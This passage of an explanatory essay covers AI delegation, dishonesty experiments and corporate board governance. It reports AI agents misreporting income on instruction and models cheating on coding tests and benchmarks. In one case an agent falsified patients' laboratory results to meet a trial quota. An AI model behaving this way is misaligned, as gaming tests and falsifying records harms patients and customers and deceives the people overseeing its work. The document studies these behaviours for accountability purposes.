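The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. The analysis covered 695 people who wrote instructions and 869 who acted as agents. When told to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and AI agents 61%. Both declared the full income in 35% of cases, but people more often compromised by declaring part of it (39%, against 4% for AI).

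Köbis and colleagues also tested six warnings, made up of three wordings, each placed either in the AI's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the request. Under the other five, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still mostly cheated in the die-roll task. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, points out in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban. A company can have its software add one to every employee's request, but someone must first anticipate the particular kind of cheating to forbid.

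### What newer models do

The AI models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Tests of 2026 models have used different tasks, so they don't show how often a current model would misreport a die roll when asked. They mostly measure whether AI cheats without being asked, and the results vary greatly between models.

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave models coding tasks in which they could pass a test by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, cheated in 97% of attempts, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September, never did. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current AI agents on ten kinds of work, and overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the task often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it.

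A good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another kind of work. Claude Opus 5 cheated in fewer than 2% of the coding tasks, but in an average of 49% of attempts across nine kinds of work in CheatBench. Asking a model what it would do is also unreliable. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks. A company should therefore test an agent on the work it will do.

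### Giving an AI a target

The tests most like company work are in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, by Li, Fung and colleagues (2025). They gave AI agents a job, some rules and a performance target that was hard to meet within the rules. In one scenario, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model changed the other 25 patients' laboratory results so that they would qualify.

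Across 12 models, several from 2026, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Grok broke the rules in 69% of runs when the instructions demanded the result and in 56% when they only made it sound desirable. A written rule therefore does not always protect people when a target conflicts with it.

If a claims manager tells an AI to cut payouts by 10% when only 4% are unjustified, the AI cannot meet the target honestly, even though she never told it to refuse valid claims. The company should estimate what honest work can achieve before setting a target, forbid the obvious ways of cheating, and count successful appeals as well as savings. Clear rules matter for staff too. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people cheated by larger amounts when the rules were ambiguous and a machine checked their claims, which is how some companies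 handle expenses.

The die-roll task is weaker evidence about how many managers would cheat. Participants could gain only 25 cents, had no colleagues or customers, and had little reason to fear punishment. A manager might cheat more for a large bonus, or less for fear of losing their job. The task does predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging and deceptive selling. The results support the conclusion that the form of an instruction affects honesty, but not that 85% of managers with a profit target will cheat.

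A company can also encourage cheating through how it chooses software. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A buyer who compares two products only by the savings they achieved could unknowingly choose the more dishonest one.

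### The argument for a responsibility gap

Delegating to AI can leave a better record than a conversation with a subordinate. But as Rahwan notes, a log that contains only "maximize my profit" doesn't show whether the user wanted the AI to cheat. If she did not, and the AI cheated anyway, it may be hard to find anyone to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that sometimes there is no one, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It can be set out like this:

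1. People are morally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can always do so.
3. The machine itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is morally responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while in use. Many of today's language models stay fixed between updates, but the second premise can still apply to them. Someone who had seen only Claude Opus 5's coding results would not have predicted its results in CheatBench.

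The argument doesn't excuse the people who set the dial to profit. Although they could not predict each false report, they could predict that the software would inflate the total, and many chose the setting for that reason. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants could see the false reports in advance. An apparent responsibility gap may exist only because someone avoided asking what the software would do.

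### Whether managers, companies or designers can fill the gap

One reply is that managers are responsible for the decision to delegate. Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 claims a year and tests show that it wrongly refuses 1% of them. The manager who deploys it knows it will harm about 100 customers, but not which ones. She is responsible for accepting that risk and for what the company does to find and compensate them. The first premise is too strong if it requires her to predict each mistake.

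This reply is convincing when the risk is known or easy to discover, but less so when a carefully tested agent does something that no test suggested. In that case there may be nobody to blame, as when a well-maintained lift fails. But engineers know much more about testing lifts than about testing AI, so it is harder to say when a company has tested an agent enough.

Another reply is that the company itself is responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake and has control over what it does. A company may meet these conditions when none of its employees does. For example, the sales department knows the target, the engineers know the error rate, and the complaints team knows which customers suffered. The company can be blamed for failing to put this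 information together.

When a company is fined, its shareholders pay and staff may lose their jobs, while the executive who set the target keeps her bonus. Holding the company responsible should therefore not replace holding individuals responsible, whether or not its directors are also legally liable.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two design conditions meant to prevent the responsibility gap. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

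The clinical-trial agent failed the tracking condition because it responded to the quota rather than to the reason for the eligibility rule, which was to keep unsuitable patients out of the trial. Naming an owner for an agent, as One NZ does, would not by itself satisfy the tracing condition, because the owner must also understand the agent well enough to foresee how it could go wrong.

These conditions are more useful than asking for a human in the loop, since a person can approve every action even when neither condition is met. But a company still has to decide whose reasons count. The AI agents that cheated on the die rolls responded very well to their users' reasons. To protect patients or customers, a system has to respond to their interests even when the person giving the instructions would rather ignore those interests.

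### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Accounts that focused on the pilots' mistakes drew attention away from how automation had shaped their situation.

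A loan officer who signs 300 refusals a day on an AI's recommendation, or a doctor who signs insurance refusals in bulk, could take the blame in the same way. Someone who signs without reading the file deserves some blame, because she knows she hasn't read it. How much depends on whether she could have refused to sign, or at least reported the problem, without being punished.

In *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis proposes looking at the user, the developer and the design of the interface people use to instruct the AI. A company could apply this by recording who set the target, the workload and the limits on what the AI may do. After a failure, investigators could ask what each of those people knew and could have changed. Without such records, they will probably be able to identify only the person who signed.

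### When the AI's values limit the advice

The experiments on cheating raise the worry that AI will do whatever its user asks. Park worries about the opposite, that an AI's built-in values may stop it from giving managers the advice their situation calls for. Park calls the range of recommendations a company can get from a model the "behavioural feasible set".

Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, Park defines the set using probabilities. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the model recommends a given option when the question is worded neutrally, and *p* the probability after the company adds context. The feasible set contains every *p* for which

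*D*(*p* ‖ *p*₀) ≤ κ.

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The limit κ represents how far the vendor's training lets the model move from its usual answer. If there are two options and the model normally favours one of them, the company can reverse the recommendation only if κ is at least

−½ ln[4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)].

This is 0.51 if the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and 1.61 if it does so 99% of the time. A company therefore needs much more room to change the advice of a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

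In one of Park's 20 scenarios, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or stop and find the source. Park asked each model for its recommendation, first neutrally and then with added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis, and collected 50 answers each time. The table shows how often the added pressure reversed a recommendation that fitted the vendor's values, such as stopping production.

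| Model | Scenarios in which it first favoured that option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before the vendor's later training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither GPT-5 mini nor Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed a recommendation about physical safety or honesty. In the nine cases about the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation in seven and Claude in one. Two companies with the same problem could therefore get different advice because they use different vendors.

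This rigidity isn't clearly a fault. A good adviser would also refuse to recommend running a contaminated factory just because competitors were catching up. A better test would add facts that should change the answer, such as proof that the contamination readings came from a faulty sensor. The untrained Llama model may have been easy to sway because it didn't consistently favor either option; on average, it chose each about half the time. Park supplied both options, so the results show limits on what the models recommend, not on which options they would come up with. Managers are more likely to miss an option if they ask the AI to draw up the shortlist.

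In a second experiment, the Llama model ranked shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability by priority in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before the later training, it put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers in 8%. Afterwards the figures were 28% and 42%. The training barely made the overall weights more equal, so it mainly replaced one set of priorities with another. A company that adopts such a model also adopts those priorities unless the company sets its own.

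Park recommends testing a model's flexibility in each area before relying on it, and repeating the tests whenever the vendor updates it. A company also needs to decide in advance where it wants the model to be rigid. It is useful for a model to always refuse to falsify patients' records, but managers should decide for themselves whether to always rank customers above employees, and defend that decision.

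Park suggests that companies could prefer to give AI the decisions their managers disagree about, because its answer would settle the argument. A manager who closes a factory on an AI's recommendation can tell the workers that the decision wasn't hers, even though she chose to ask the AI and could have rejected its answer.

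## AI in the boardroom and the duties of directors

In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government gave an AI a voting seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund controls many of the country's largest oil, uranium, railway and electricity companies. It has assets of $96 billion (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*).

### SKAI's vote at Samruk-Kazyna

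The AI is called SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence. It uses a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, the fund's documents and every board decision since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. On this board, those matters include the price of new shares, the terms of large bond issues and the purchase of 10% or more of another company.

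At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to KZT 721 billion. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The earlier year has fewer contracts than producers, so one of those figures is probably wrong. The mistake may be a misprint in the statement rather than SKAI's, but a director should question such a discrepancy.

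*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* reports that SKAI has taken part in six meetings. Neither account includes how SKAI voted, so they don't show whether it has ever disagreed with the people on the board.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people and SKAI. If all seven people vote, SKAI can at most turn a 4–3 result into a tie. If a tied proposal fails, SKAI can block proposals but can't get one passed. If the chair has a casting vote, the prime minister, who chairs the board, decides ties. But if one person is absent and the others split 3–3, SKAI's vote decides the outcome.

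The fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director, one without ties to the management it oversees. The fund's later reports list SKAI separately from the four independent directors. The later listing is more accurate, because SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies and depends on documents the fund supplies. A human director who distrusts a report can check it by calling a supplier or visiting a building site.

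### The legal objection and the pilot

Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator says SKAI's appointment breaches national law. The lawyer Ospanov (2025) sets out the likely grounds in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*. The law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons (human beings) to be directors and forbids directors to delegate their work. Someone has to upload SKAI's documents and sign its ballot in postal votes, and a court could regard this as delegation.

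The fund has replied that, under a special law, its only shareholder, the government, elects the board. Ospanov points out that a rule about who elects directors doesn't change who is eligible. A director who was absent or outvoted could ask a court to overturn a decision if the board had broken the required procedure. A shareholder could also do so, but the only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court overturns a decision in which SKAI took part.

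SKAI was still on the board in 2026. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft listing document for the fund's railway company, describes it as an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis" to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. A pilot normally has a test of success, such as how often SKAI found errors that the other members missed, but the fund's reports don't mention one.

In November 2026 investigators detained the chief executive who had introduced SKAI, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The following month the president appointed a successor and ordered another reform of the fund. Smolina's account doesn't connect these events with SKAI, and the suspicion is unproven. Even if it is correct, an AI that works from official documents would have had little chance of detecting what people kept out of them.

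### Advising the board without a vote

In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock market, to acknowledge using an AI agent in its boardroom work. Birchall, citing *The Times*, reports that directors and executives use it to plan agendas, analyse material before meetings and reduce their biases. The agent has no vote, so the directors remain responsible for every decision. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) reports that International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi has an AI, Aiden Insight, as a non-voting observer on its board.

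An adviser without a vote can still have real authority, particularly over the agenda. Suppose an agent ranks 20 possible topics and the board has time for eight. If nobody looks at the other 12, the agent has decided what the board will ignore, which could matter more than one vote in eight. The chair could prevent this by briefly reviewing the rejected topics before each meeting.

Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, a job that usually falls to the chair. The AI then effectively decides the outcome, although it has no formal authority. At a company that buys many others, one director uses AI more safely by asking it to argue against every deal. The other directors hear objections that a colleague might find awkward to raise, and they still have to answer them and decide.

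### Why company law requires a person

Delaware, where many of the largest US companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. A legislature could remove that requirement, but adapting directors' duties to AI would be harder.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and think before they decide. Courts rarely ask whether the decision was good. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith, and a shareholder who sues has to show otherwise. The evidence is usually about what the directors read, asked and discussed. An AI can process all the board papers in seconds, but it is unclear what would count as carelessness by an AI. A court might instead have to examine how people chose, trained and tested it.

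The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests before their own. Software has no personal financial interests or friendships, but it can reflect its vendor's priorities, as the Llama model did in Park's experiment. When it does, the company's interests can conflict with the vendor's without the board knowing.

Directors are also personally liable, and a court can order them to pay damages or ban them from running companies. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that "a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law". This difference between human directors and AI is smaller than it looks, because insurance usually pays when outside directors are sued successfully, and an insurer could pay for an AI's mistakes too. However, a human director still has a reputation to lose, which gives her a reason to be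 careful.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff or from experts chosen with reasonable care. Because the law refers to people, it is unclear whether it would protect a director who relied on an AI's answer alone. A director's case is stronger if a member of staff has checked the AI's analysis and presents it to the board.

### Li's artificial fiduciaries

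In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li proposes changing the law so that AI can serve as an independent director. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest. According to Heminway's summary in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), AI directors would hold a minority of the seats and have a status between a human director and a tool. Legislatures would drop the rule that directors must be natural persons but require a certain number of human directors. They would also set the AI directors' terms and voting rights, and let shareholders take legal action against them.

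Li argues that this would reduce three weaknesses of human boards: the cost of managers serving themselves, doubts about directors' independence, and uneven quality. The idea builds on a proposal by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson to let companies hire a firm, instead of individual directors, to provide board services.

Li suggests training the AI on past decisions, which could teach it to approve whatever management proposes. Suppose a board approved 98 of management's last 100 proposals. An AI that always voted yes would match 98% of those decisions but never stop a bad proposal. It would need to learn from how the decisions turned out, but a large acquisition can take years to succeed or fail. Li's safeguards include varied data, impartial programmers and procedures for choosing and evaluating the AI.

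An AI on the board may be less independent if management chooses it. The head of Diligent, which sells software to boards, described the company's board bot to one chief executive, who replied, half joking, that he would replace a couple of his directors with it. A chief executive who can pick the software that supervises him has little reason to worry about its oversight. The human independent directors or the shareholders would have to choose it, and management should not be able to change its settings.

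Li also discusses the risk that human directors will give the AI's view too much weight. They could also give it too little, since the teachers who ranked essays with an AI treated its vote as secondary even though it was equal to theirs. A company could check for both problems by having its human directors record their views before they see the AI's, then tracking how often they change their minds and whether the changes are improvements.

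Someone who sues an AI director can recover only as much money as is available to pay the claim. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that liability for harm caused by AI should pass up the chain of ownership until it reaches a well-funded organisation with human investors and a human governing body. If there is no such organisation, the individual investors should pay. Under that rule, a company could not avoid a claim by putting its AI in a subsidiary with no assets.

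Heminway reports that Delaware plans to legislate for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which AI would direct instead of people. Li's proposal is much more cautious because it keeps a human majority who can outvote the AI. Even so, Heminway is not persuaded that boards should start adding AI directors. But she asks how different Li's AI directors really are from the public AI tools that human directors already rely on.

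### Petrin's forecast of merged boards

In *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), the legal scholar Martin Petrin predicted that a single program would eventually take over the roles of all the directors, which he called a "fused board". He expected the board and the executives below it to merge later into one AI-run management.

There is some logic to this. Companies have boards of several people partly because no one person has all the necessary knowledge, and separate executives partly because directors work part-time. Neither reason applies to a program that has all that knowledge and never stops working.

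But a group also catches its members' mistakes. If five directors each judge a proposal correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. Five copies of a program that is 70% accurate will be right only 70% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes. This objection becomes weaker as AI improves, since a program that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than the five directors' majority vote.

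A more lasting objection is that a merged management would set its own targets, pursue them and report on its own success. Boards are separate from executives so that someone else can judge the results. Owners who adopted Petrin's model would need an outside check, perhaps a second AI from another vendor or a small group of people with the power to replace the first AI. They would also have to decide what the company is for, because better predictions can't settle how much profit to give up for safer working conditions.

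So far, few boards seem to share their decision-making with AI. McEnteggart told Birchall that boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors, knows of boards that have given an AI a seat and a vote but calls this "very uncommon".

### Two Australian judgments

Australian courts commented on directors' use of AI in two judgments in 2026. In the first, *ASIC v Bekier*, the corporate regulator had sued former directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment over how they dealt with risks such as money laundering. Drawing on a note by the law firm Clayton Utz, *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Federal Court accepted that directors now commonly use AI to get through their board papers. The court objected to the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on AI summaries without an agreed policy, and added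 that technology can help directors understand but cannot replace their judgment.

The court did not hold anyone liable for using a summary tool. Its comments on AI were not necessary to its decision, so other courts may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them.

In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, two director-shareholders of a private company wanted to remove a third. They asked ChatGPT how to do it instead of getting legal advice. ChatGPT treated him as an underperforming employee and cited a clause in the company's constitution that didn't exist. Justice Black remarked that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser", and held that the two directors' conduct was oppressive under section 232 of the Corporations Act, which protects shareholders from unfair treatment.

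| Case | What the court decided | What it said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| *ASIC v Bekier* | Whether Star's leaders had breached their duties | Summaries are acceptable, but private use without a policy is not |
| *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber* | Two directors had oppressed a third shareholder | ChatGPT was not a prudent adviser |

The holding in *Drebber* is about how the two directors treated their colleague. They would probably have lost even if a friend had given them the same plan, and good advice from ChatGPT would not have excused unfair conduct. The case is also a clear example of automation bias, because they could have discovered that the clause was false by reading the company's constitution. It is a first-instance decision about three people in a private company, and Neely concedes that two such cases are weak evidence of how the law will develop.

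In both cases the court relied on minutes and emails. Neely concludes that a board's minutes should let a stranger distinguish the AI's analysis from the directors' reasoning. Similarly, Uber lost its case in Amsterdam because it couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed.

A board's policy on AI summaries should avoid giving every director the same one. Suppose a 500-page set of board papers contains one important warning, and an AI summary has a 30% chance of leaving it out. If five directors read the same summary, there is a 30% chance that none of them sees the warning. If each director makes a separate summary and the omissions are independent, the chance falls to 0.2%. Summaries from the same software will often leave out the same things, so the real figure would be between the two. A board could approve two or three secure tools and have at least one director read each paper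 in full.

### What a board must know about AI agents below it

Most decisions AI makes in a company never reach the board. A bank's directors don't discuss individual loans, but they have a duty to oversee how the bank makes them. In Delaware this is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients.

Directors can breach this duty by making no real effort to set up a system that informs them of serious legal risks, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. In both cases a shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. An honest but poor attempt is normally enough to protect them.

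The duty became more demanding in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, an opinion Strine wrote as chief justice. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court let the case proceed because food safety was the most important legal risk for a company that sold only food.

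For an insurer whose AI agent decides claims, the duty would probably work like this:

| Situation | Likely breach? |
|---|---|
| The board has never arranged to hear about wrongful refusals | Yes, if it knew that this was a central legal risk |
| Reports show for a year that the agent is breaking the law, and the directors knowingly do nothing | Yes |
| The board investigates and chooses a remedy that fails | No |
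| The agent sets lawful prices that lose money | No, because courts treat this as ordinary business risk |

The Caremark duty does little for the people whose claims the insurer refused, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Strine would therefore add stronger duties to outsiders. He proposes that, at least at first, companies should pay for the harm their AI causes even if nobody was careless, and that not understanding the AI should never be a defence. Companies should also have to show that their AI is safer and more reliable than people deciding alone.

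Strine advises directors to start by asking how their company uses AI to make money. If a bank uses AI to screen loans, its directors should see the system work from both a loan officer's and a customer's point of view. They should ask how it decides and what stops it from using race or gender. Strine draws a comparison with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron had supposedly protected itself against a fall in its share price through separate entities, but those entities were funded almost entirely with Enron's own shares. If the price fell, the protection would lose its value just when Enron needed it. Strine thinks the board would have seen the flaw if it had asked for a plain explanation.

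Boards have too little time to do this for every system. A board that spent ten minutes on each of 50 AI agents would need more than eight hours. Strine recommends a committee for the main legal and ethical risks of the company's industry, so that the audit committee doesn't have to handle everything. The named owner of each high-risk agent could report its errors, overrides and complaints to that committee, which would take the worst problems to the full board. Strine also wants companies to make employees feel free to raise concerns and to base pay on more than sales. Both measures are useful because the staff who work with an agent may notice a problem before it appears in any report.

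Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, encourages directors to use AI to test their preliminary decisions, provided that they don't defer to it blindly or use it to escape responsibility. He suggests that regulators, investors and courts may eventually expect this, and could judge directors by what they might have found out with AI as well as by what they knew. Hindsight could make such a standard unfair. After a factory explodes, it is easy to write the question that would have revealed the danger, but the directors would have had to think of it beforehand.

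### How many boards are reviewing what stays human

In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make as AI improves. Board Intelligence, where Jørgensen is an executive, sells AI software to boards, so it benefits if other boards think they are falling behind. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The figure counts boards that are still reviewing the question, so it doesn't show which decisions they will leave to people.

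In July 2026, Deloitte, which sells audit and consulting services to companies, reported that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised the use of AI in board work, and that most had no AI policy specifically for the board. Directors of these companies may be using AI anyway, each to make a private summary of the same confidential papers.
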